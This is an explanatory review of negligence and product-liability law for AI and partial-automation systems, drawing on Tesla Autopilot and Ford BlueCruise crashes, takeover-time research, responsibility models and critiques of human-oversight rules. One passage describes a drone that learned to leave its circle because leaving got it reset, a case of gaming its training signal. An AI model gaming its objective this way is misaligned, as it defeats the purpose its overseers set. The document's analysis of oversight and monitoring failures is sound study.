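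Courts often decide how much care is reasonable by using a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose reading an AI agent's proposal takes $2 worth of an employee's time, and one proposal in 1,000 would cause a loss of $10,000. If reading would catch every harmful proposal, it prevents an average loss of $10 per proposal, and skipping it is negligent. If the harm is so well hidden that reading would catch only one harmful proposal in ten, it prevents an average loss of $1, and skipping it is not negligent.

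Professionals have to show the skill and care that competent members of their profession ordinarily show. What other doctors do is therefore strong, but not always conclusive, evidence of what a doctor should do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held that customary practice did not protect ophthalmologists who had failed to test a patient for glaucoma. A radiologist who accepted an AI's clean reading because all her colleagues do the same would have a good, though not certain, defence in most courts.

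Using an AI tool does not remove these duties. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, notes that a doctor who relies on a tool to choose a treatment still faces an ordinary malpractice claim, and that courts expect her to understand the tool well enough to use it carefully. Otherwise, people could escape their duties by buying a more advanced computer and leaving its manufacturer to pay.

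### Should the standard allow for limited attention?

People are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then stepping in quickly. Selbst describes two ways for courts to respond. They could treat extraordinary attention as a skill that anyone using such a machine must have, and anything less as negligence. This has precedent, since bus and railway companies have traditionally owed passengers the highest practicable degree of care. Or courts could hold that the reasonable person does not have to do what an average person cannot. Selbst expects the first approach to discourage people from using the technology and the second to leave more victims without compensation.

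Existing law gives some support to the stricter approach. The legal scholar Mark Grady observed that people are liable for momentary lapses under negligence law, although nobody can avoid them all. Selbst replies that we accept this because such lapses are exceptional, whereas in a car that hands control back to its driver they could become the main cause of accidents. The driver would then be liable for failing to do something most people cannot do, which is the legal version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

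The case for leniency depends on why the overseer was inattentive. It is strong for a driver whose mind wandered after an hour on an empty motorway, but much weaker for one who started a game on his phone, as Huang probably did, because an average person can leave a phone alone. Automation may increase the temptation, but that is a better reason to fault the design than to excuse the driver.

Some machine errors are hard to catch however attentive the overseer is. Selbst distinguishes between obvious errors and errors that a human cannot recognise. His example of an obvious error is a drone that was supposed to fly to the centre of a circle. It learned to leave the circle instead, because whenever it left, its trainers switched it off and put it back in the middle. If the same software had been giving instructions to a person with a joystick, a reasonable operator would have ignored the instruction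 to leave the circle. But many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, and their users often cannot tell a mistake from a discovery. Selbst argues that courts would then have to hold users liable for all such errors or for none, and that courts are unlikely to hold them liable for all of them.

This argument assumes it was reasonable to use the tool at all. A hospital can check how a tool performed on patients like its own before buying it, and a doctor can order a second test when the stakes are high. Negligence law can require these precautions even if nobody could have spotted the particular error.

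Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a proposal on the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology website, goes further. He argues that if a hospital buys an AI because it sees what doctors cannot, the burden of checking its output is practically infinite, and the Hand formula gives no useful answer. He therefore thinks courts should apply the formula to precautions that organisations can take. A deployer would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do, for example by having a judge write down her reasoning before she sees an AI's risk score. The deployer would also have to show users when the AI is working outside its training conditions, and train them to deal with its failures.

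Htin proposes that courts presume a developer was negligent if its AI causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. Developers and deployers would both have to keep monitoring the system after its release. The proposal places duties on the organisations with most control over the overseer's job, but the rebuttal may be too easy, because a company can document every step of a general standard and still ship an approval screen that nobody can use properly.

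### Two tests for a defective design

A claimant who blames the machine will usually have to challenge its design or warnings, because a manufacturing defect exists only if a particular unit departs from its intended design. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. The judge rejected this because the claimants had no evidence that the car's software differed from what Tesla had intended (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025).

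Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The test seems to suit the case of a driver who trusted a car that then steered into a barrier, but courts limit it to products and situations about which ordinary people have definite expectations.

The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows how narrow the consumer-expectations test can be. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her four-day-old Model X with the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in drive and pressed the accelerator, and the car pinned her against a wall. She relied on that test alone, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to start a car. She lost because the court thought ordinary consumers had no settled expectations about how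 the car's safety features should work together in such unusual circumstances. The trial judge had said she might be right that the car was defective, but she had given up the other way of proving it.

California courts have accepted the test for a bus without a handrail within a passenger's reach and for airbags that failed to inflate. The state's supreme court has said the test would cover a new car whose steering suddenly failed as it left the dealership. A claimant whose car swerved off a clear, straight road might therefore be able to use it, but one whose car failed to recognise a lorry parked sideways at dusk would probably need another test.

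That other test is the risk–utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In Florida, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California calls this the risk–benefit test and puts less of the burden of proof on claimants. Once they prove that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. These factors are close to those in the Hand formula.

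The risk–utility test usually requires expert evidence, which is expensive. In a case reported by Insurance Journal (2026), a driver named Wilson-Wolf blamed Tesla's touchscreen for her crash but called no expert. She offered no evidence that a safer alternative was feasible and nothing to rule out other causes, and the judge ruled for Tesla without a trial.

### When inattention is evidence of a defect

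Manufacturers have to consider how people will use a product, including foreseeable misuse. If a design makes inattention more likely, or does little about inattention that the developer knows is common, a claimant can use the overseer's failure as evidence against the design.

The claimants in *Benavides* did this. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had raised his speed to 62 miles an hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured. McGee admitted that he had not been looking, and nobody disputed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made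 it less severe.

The claimants' experts said that Tesla could have prevented it too. They first criticized Tesla for letting Autopilot work on roads like this one, although the owner's manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. As an alternative design, they pointed to General Motors' Super Cruise, which drivers could not switch on outside the conditions it was built for. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that carmakers build in such limits.

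The second criticism concerned driver monitoring. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car issued a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. One expert proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts. Tesla had recorded McGee's behaviour, so it was foreseeable. Other owners had been defeating the steering-wheel sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

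An overseer's inattention does not by itself prove a defect, because people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. The claimants' experts conceded that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot and that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. In June 2025, the court still let the design claim go to trial. It found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent, and the claimants did not have to rule out every other possibility at that stage. The jury later found Tesla liable (Marquette Law School, 2025).

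A similar argument could apply to AI agents. If a developer's own records show that users approve almost everything, careless approval is foreseeable. Alternative designs might require approval less often, clearly list the files the agent is about to delete, or make deletions reversible. However, an employer who loses data may not be able to bring a product liability claim. Selbst notes that some states don't allow tort claims for purely economic losses and leave them to contract law.

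### Warnings and the attentive user

Developers reply that their products are safe if people use them as instructed. Tesla has said that its features are for "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal (2025). In *Benavides*, it also said that industry guidance left the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system, that Autopilot matched the best technology of 2019, and that no manufacturer has to make a product foolproof. McGee's testimony helped Tesla, because he said he knew that the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job.

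Tesla's last point is correct under Florida law, which does not require manufacturers to choose the safest possible design. But a warning does not excuse every dangerous design. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out should not settle for a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The argument about the attentive user is therefore weakest when the developer knows that many customers will be inattentive and has an affordable way to deal with it.

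A claimant can also bring a separate claim for failure to warn, which requires showing that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. Manufacturers do not have to warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. The judge instead asked whether it was obvious that Autopilot could not be relied on to avoid a collision, and thought reasonable people could disagree about that, given the product's name and what Tesla and Elon Musk had said about it. McGee had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes.

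The messages on the car's display told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention that he could otherwise kill someone. The court considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The owner's manual did mention injury and death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, this normally defeats a claim that the warnings were inadequate, because better wording would not have helped someone who did not read it. The court made an exception because the manual was available only electronically, and a jury could find that Tesla had made it too hard to reach.

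These rules give developers a reason to add more warnings, which can make oversight worse. Selbst cites research by Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely on software that alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations. The software produced so many alerts that doctors began to ignore them or turn them off. It also kept a record of this, which a patient's lawyer could later use against the doctor.

### Judging the machine as if it were a person

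Some scholars would judge what the machine did rather than its design. If a human driver would be negligent for running a red light, the company behind a self-driving system would be liable when its system does the same, and nobody would need to find the flaw in its code.

Abbott proposes this rule for machines that do a job a person could do, once the supplier has proved that they are safer than a reasonable person. Until then, the supplier would remain strictly liable. Strict liability could also return if, for example, Tesla showed that its cars should cause one death every 200 million miles, but claimants proved that the real figure was one every 50 million. The rule would cover the driving software but not the engine, since no human driver could replace an engine. The supplier would still pay any damages. Abbott aims to encourage safer automation by reducing suppliers' liability, and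 he accepts that victims would find it harder to recover damages.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a similar rule for cars. They want legislatures to create a "computer driver" category and make the manufacturer liable when the computer driver is negligent. The computer would be held to the standard of a reasonable driver, which Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, distinguishes from an average driver. A good overall safety record would not excuse a negligent act. In a separate paper on acceptable safety, Koopman and Widen require automated vehicles to avoid negligent driving as well as to be no more dangerous than human drivers overall.

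Abbott wants a negligence rule because he thinks the present law is too hard on manufacturers, while Widen and Koopman want one partly because product liability is a poor remedy for everyday crashes. Whether the rule would help manufacturers or claimants depends on how strict product liability is in practice. *Harcourt* and the Wilson-Wolf case suggest that it is often not very strict, and that many claimants would rather prove that a car drove badly than that a better design was available.

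*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) divides driving into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, and limits when a manufacturer can blame the human. A person supervising the car would have to intervene when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should, and the car would need effective driver monitoring. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes a short period after the car asks the human to take over during which she cannot be at fault as a matter of law. If a legislature set the period at ten seconds, a driver who crashed four seconds after the request would not be at fault. A fixed period gives certainty, but it will be too short for some emergencies and longer than necessary for others.

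These proposals need a clear standard of good human performance, which may not exist. Researchers have been trying to define good driving for more than a century and still have no common framework, according to *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025). Juries have decided cases without one, but a company writing software needs to know the standard in advance. Comparing an AI with a human is even harder outside driving. An AI that misses a tumour no doctor could have seen has done no worse than a reasonable doctor, even if it was bought to find such tumours.

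Abbott would eventually reverse the comparison and hold people to the standard of a "reasonable computer". Once computers are safer and practical to use, a person who caused an accident that a computer would have avoided would be liable, even if she had done her best. This may be sensible for someone who insists on driving herself, but it works badly for overseers. A doctor would take a legal risk whenever she overruled the AI, even though the hospital employs her partly to notice when it is wrong.

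Other scholars doubt that the law needs a new category. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, argues from an economic model that existing negligence and product-safety rules can handle crashes involving both humans and algorithms. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility* (2019), by contrast, argues that neither driver negligence nor product defects will suit a world of automated cars, and calls for a new compensation system. A proposal published by the Cato Institute would make carmakers responsible under a single scheme covering all cars on public roads, on the grounds that negligence rules work better in theory than in practice. For AI products in general, *Humans Outside the Loop* recommends shifting liability from the people who supervise a system to the people whose choices shaped it.

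### When the deployer answers for the overseer

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A patient injured by a hospital employee's careless use of an AI can therefore normally claim from the hospital, which is much more likely than the employee to be able to pay.

Vicarious liability depends on the employee having been negligent. If a court decides that no reasonable person could have caught the AI's mistake, the employee is not at fault and the employer is not vicariously liable. The victim then has to show that the employer was negligent itself, perhaps because it gave one person too many alerts to check or never trained her for the system's failures. If courts treat overseers more leniently, victims will depend more on duties like those Htin proposes.

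Employers are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, who control how they do their work. Abbott considers treating a machine like an employee, so that its owner would be liable for what it did. He rejects this because manufacturers are better placed to make machines safer, and because owners are often the victims.

### Dividing the damages

Suppose a self-employed courier leases a van with driver assistance from a delivery company. While she is looking at her phone, the van hits a cyclist whom the system failed to detect, and the cyclist suffers a loss of $900,000. A jury finds the courier 60% at fault for not watching the road, the system's developer 30% for weak driver monitoring, and the delivery company 10% for sending messages that couriers had to answer while driving.

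If liability is several, each party owes only its own share: $540,000 for the courier, $270,000 for the developer and $90,000 for the company. If the courier has no money or insurance, the cyclist receives $360,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $900,000 from the developer, which can then recover the company's $90,000 share. That leaves the developer paying $810,000, though it is only 30% at fault. If the cyclist collects from the company instead, the company can recover $270,000 from the developer but still pays $630,000, even though its share of the fault is 10%. Some states avoid this by dividing the insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The developer is three times as much at fault as the company, so they would pay $675,000 and $225,000 respectively.

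| Situation | Cyclist receives | Courier pays | Developer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone can pay | $900,000 | $540,000 | $270,000 | $90,000 |
| Several liability, courier insolvent | $360,000 | $0 | $270,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several, courier insolvent, cyclist collects from developer | $900,000 | $0 | $810,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several, courier's share divided among the others | $900,000 | $0 | $675,000 | $225,000 |

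The courier's employment status matters as much as these rules. If she were an employee, the company would be vicariously liable for her 60% as well as its own 10%. It would owe $630,000 even under several liability, and the cyclist would be paid in full.

Suppose instead that the van hits a wall and the courier suffers the $900,000 loss. With the same shares of fault, she would recover the other parties' 40%, or $360,000, in a state with pure comparative fault. In the many states that bar claimants who are more than 50% at fault, she would recover nothing, even though the developer's design was defective and the company was careless. If the jury had put her share at exactly 50%, she would have received $450,000 in those states. A developer sued there by an injured overseer can therefore save a great deal by persuading the jury to raise the overseer's share from 50% to 51%. The developer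 gains much less from the same shift when the victim is a cyclist, because the bar then depends on the cyclist's fault.

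## How much can a human overseer be expected to catch?

Applying the reasonable-person standard requires knowing what people can actually catch. Most measurements come from driving, because cars record what the driver did and investigators can work out how long a danger was in view. In many crashes the driver had enough time to act but was not looking, while in others even an attentive driver would have had almost no time.

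### Why people miss a machine's errors

People get worse at spotting problems when they watch for a long time and little happens, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. Rare problems are also harder to spot. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second of video to reach 80% accuracy. When only 1% of clips contained one, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. So as a machine improves and its errors become rarer, each remaining error probably becomes harder to catch.

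Complacency is different because it involves a belief that the machine will handle the task. Several studies of drivers on real roads, the latest from 2025, found that people handled phones and in-car screens more with Level 2 systems on than when driving manually. Others found that drivers looked away from the road for longer with the systems on. Some of this inattention is deliberate, like texting, and some is mind-wandering that a driver may not notice.

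Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. People may do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate.

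But people also reject good advice. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Telling overseers to be more sceptical is therefore not enough. They have to work out which outputs are wrong, and Green finds that they are usually bad at this.

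Automation can also erode the skills that an overseer needs in an emergency. Green takes this concern from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who also pointed out that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. Doctors who rely on AI could plausibly lose skill in this way, but we can't tell from this argument how much they would lose or how quickly.

Overseers may not know who is in control. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. In 111 of them, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the car kept controlling its speed. The agency examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested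 paused their lane-centring when the driver steered and then resumed it, so Tesla could have prevented much of this confusion with a different design.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment a car asks for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

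Many of these experiments use simulators. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people drove 18 scenarios that varied the visibility, the gap to the car ahead and how that car changed speed. They took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and none of the three factors significantly changed this. The gap and the other car's speed changes did affect how long they then needed to bring their own car under control. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially, so simulator results may not carry over to the road.

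A car should give its driver more than the average takeover time, because some people take much longer and a driver who has just touched the brake has not yet avoided the hazard. Researchers have recommended total warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times from these recommendations and found an average margin of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A request can also come too early, because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. If a legislature adopted Widen and Koopman's idea of a period after a handoff in which the driver cannot be at fault, it would need to make that period much longer than the average takeover time.

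These measurements suit Level 3 cars. With driver assistance, there may be no request to take over. The driver has to notice the danger and also realise that the car will not deal with it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in Chengdu. Neither car asked the driver to take over in any test. When the cars drifted out of their lanes on fast bends, their lane-departure warnings came 0.4 to 0.8 seconds beforehand. At 60 kilometres an hour, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

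The researchers calculate that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to correct a lane departure and 4.12 seconds to deal with an obstacle. Both numbers are poor measures of what ordinary drivers can do, because they include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers took over from a car that had failed to recognise an obstacle. These drivers were young, experienced and expecting trouble, and had been told to step in when two seconds or less remained.

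Li and colleagues also reconstruct a real crash from October 2022. A car took a motorway exit at 111 kilometres an hour without slowing for the bend. Its system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before the car hit a guardrail, and gave no warning. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before impact, within 1.65 seconds of the steering stopping. That was faster than the 2.72-second average, but still too late. A court could fault the driver for not braking earlier, as the car approached the bend too fast, but hardly for taking over slowly.

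Other failures leave the human much more time to react. NHTSA was able to measure how long the hazard had been visible for 109 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

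These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out every driver who intervened successfully. The times are also measured from when the hazard came into view, which may be some time before a driver could tell that Autopilot would not respond. The 42 crashes in which the hazard was visible for two to five seconds are the hardest to judge. A quick driver could have avoided some of them, but a driver who waited a moment to see whether the car would brake might not have.

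| Failure | Seconds available to the driver |
|---|---|
| Lane departures on the Chengdu track, after the warning | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Motorway exit crash, after the system stopped steering | 2.4 |
| Autopilot crashes (109) | under 2 in 7%; 2 to 5 in 39%; 5 to 10 in 37%; 10 or more in 17% |
| Ford crash in Philadelphia, 2024 | about 5, or 7.9 at the speed limit |
| Ford crash in San Antonio, 2024 | about 12 |

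### What driver monitoring misses

The two Ford crashes show how a driver can fail to use the time available, even with a camera monitoring the driver's eyes. On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles an hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Mustang's driver was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The road was lit, and a driver further ahead had seen the Honda and swerved around it.

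The Ford's driver was using the car's screen to find his way to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system gave no alert because it was triggered only by five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

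Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was going 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen, but a photograph from the car's camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone else sit in the same position and look at a phone, the system recorded this as looking at the road. The NTSB put most of the blame on the driver's impairment and distraction, but said Ford had contributed by letting BlueCruise run at such a speed in a work zone.

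NHTSA found a similar weakness in Teslas. Before a recall in December 2023, drivers had crashed while meeting the requirements of Autopilot's attention checks. A log without alerts is therefore weak evidence that a driver was paying attention.

Better monitoring is possible. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that can detect repeated short glances away from the road. Such a system would probably have caught the San Antonio driver's behaviour sooner, but might not have changed it. He had already received two alerts for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and had gone back to the screen.

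We still don't know whether partial automation makes crashes more or less common overall. Tesla insists that its system makes driving safer, but the two sides disputed this at the *Benavides* trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*. The data that companies report can't settle the question. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of a crash automatically only if airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags go off in just 18% of the crashes that police report. The NTSB found in 2026 that Ford's data collection did not transmit airbag deployments. Even a lower crash rate would not show that drivers are good overseers, because the system might be preventing more crashes than inattentive drivers let happen.

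### Measuring the human's share of influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much an overseer influences outcomes on average. They start with the uncertainty about what will happen, and calculate how much of it remains once we know what the machine did. The remainder is the human's contribution:

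human's share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, and Y is what the machine observed, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when we know Y. The share is 0 if the machine's behaviour completely determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine.

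Suppose an AI labels half of all scans suspicious and half clear, and a doctor makes the final decision. The AI is wrong about 20% of scans, equally often in each direction. The doctor catches half of these errors and never overrules a correct label, so she departs from the AI on 10% of scans. Without knowing the AI's label, the final decision is like a coin toss, and H(Z) is 1 bit. With the label, we can predict her decision correctly 90% of the time:

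H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is 47%. If the hospital buys an AI that is wrong only 2% of the time and she still catches half its errors, her share falls to 8%.

| AI's error rate | Scans on which the doctor overrules it | Doctor's share | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 47% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 29% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 8% | 1% |

The doctor halves the number of errors in every row, so her share falls only because she has less to correct. A small share doesn't mean that the overseer is useless, because removing her would double the hospital's errors even in the last row.

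The share does not measure fault either. A driver who plays a game and never intervenes has a share of zero, since the car decides everything, but he may still be at fault. The model also averages over many cases, while Chockler and Halpern's score concerns a single event. A doctor with an average share of 8% still scores 1 on their measure for a missed tumour if she could have changed the outcome on her own.

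Douer and Meyer prove that the human's share falls as the machine improves, assuming that the human is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and weighs mistakes the same way the machine does. In their main example, an autonomous weapon classifies targets and a human can approve or stop each attack. The human's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, on a standard statistical scale of sensitivity. In the model, the share is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it. That result depends on ignoring time, a serious omission for any system that acts within seconds.

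Real people are less rational than the model assumes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer had 60 students play factory inspectors who judged whether items were defective from the length of a rectangle. Each student got advice from a weaker system and a better one. For the half given the harder version of the task, the model predicted that the human's share of responsibility would fall from 69% with the weaker system to 12% with the better one. It actually fell from 77% to 46%. These students relied too much on their own judgment and would have done better by simply following the better system.

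This seems to contradict automation bias, but the setting was unusual. The students had up to 30 seconds for each item and learned immediately whether they had been right. Few overseers get such quick feedback, and many have other work to do. The experiment does show that a person with the last word can make a good system worse by intervening badly.

The model's result also depends on how we define the outcome. For example, Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests. If the outcome is only whether a requested command runs, the agent's behaviour never varies, because it always asks to go ahead, and the formula gives the user a share of 100%. If the outcome is instead which command runs, and we assume that the agent proposes 1,000 different commands equally often and users reject 3% of each, the user's share is about 2%. The second definition is closer to what people usually mean by control,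 but the formula provides no basis for choosing it.

### Can oversight rules protect faulty systems?

Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such rules can do harm because officials can answer complaints that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by saying that a human will check its output, and then adopt it without fixing the problem. If people cannot check the output reliably, the danger remains. The rules also let officials and suppliers blame a frontline worker, as Elish's account of moral crumple zones would predict.

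Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew that the program could be wrong and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the scores if they aren't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries about errors still apply if they are.

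Green also discusses a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, since they chose to use it. But he also calls the match clearly incorrect, so a careful investigator could have caught the error. The investigators and the people who gave them the system could both be at fault.

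Strong evidence supports Green's claim that oversight is unreliable. In the studies he cites, automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their system's errors. All of this evidence predates the current generation of AI, so it may not describe how well people check today's systems.

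His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems has less support. *Loomis* and the official statements he quotes show that courts and agencies use human oversight to justify algorithms, but not how often an agency would have rejected an algorithm if it could not promise oversight. Measuring that would require comparing similar agencies with and without such rules.

Others reply that oversight can improve if organisations design it properly. Htin notes that US railway regulators already require training on the limits of automated train control. He argues for similar training in AI oversight but does not measure its effect. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, citing experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. Training also reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

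Design can also make the overseer's lapses less dangerous. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for not requiring the car's speed-limiting system to be on. At 45 miles an hour, the Philadelphia driver would have had nearly three more seconds, and the car's collision-avoidance system would have been more likely to warn her earlier or soften the impact.

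Green would keep some human oversight, but he proposes that a government agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. Private deployers could test their oversight too. A hospital could slip scans that its AI is known to misread into the ordinary workload and count how many its doctors catch. If they caught 30%, the hospital could not reasonably treat their review as a dependable safeguard. The result would also give a court some evidence of what a careful doctor there could be expected to notice.

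## How have courts and prosecutors divided responsibility for crashes?

In August 2025 a jury put a third of the fault on Tesla for a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo on 25 April 2019, even though the driver, George McGee, had plenty of time to stop. It was the first verdict against the company over a fatal Autopilot crash. McGee was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up, according to Marquette Law School. He accepted that a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour.

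### What the car detected in Key Largo

McGee's car had detected the stop sign, the line painted across the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet. It did not brake or give an audible warning of any of them, according to the June 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away, Autopilot switched itself off, showing a message on the display but giving no reason.

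McGee's use of the accelerator complicates the question of responsibility. The car's adaptive cruise control would not go above 45 miles an hour on a road like this one. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the pedal, and a little over a minute before the crash the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The automatic steering stayed on. He had pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way down, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had also disabled the emergency brakes, which could work at up to 90 miles an hour.

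In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collects data for developing future features and cannot steer or brake. If so, they show what a later car might do but are little evidence of whether this one malfunctioned. Tesla added that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and could be hit from behind. That risk is a good reason for caution about automatic braking but a weaker reason for not warning the driver, although Tesla also argued that drivers learn to ignore a car that warns them too often.

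### Why McGee was not the sole cause as a matter of law

Benavides Leon's family and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, sued, alleging that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for and monitored drivers poorly, and because the car neither warned McGee nor braked for the hazards it had detected.

Tesla's best evidence was about braking. Its expert had tested a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo to show that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. Judge Beth Bloom excluded the daylight tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles an hour, because they were too unlike the accident. She allowed the night-time tests, in which the cars approached the side of a Chevrolet at about 60 miles an hour. The claimants could object that the expert had left the cars' driver-assistance systems off.

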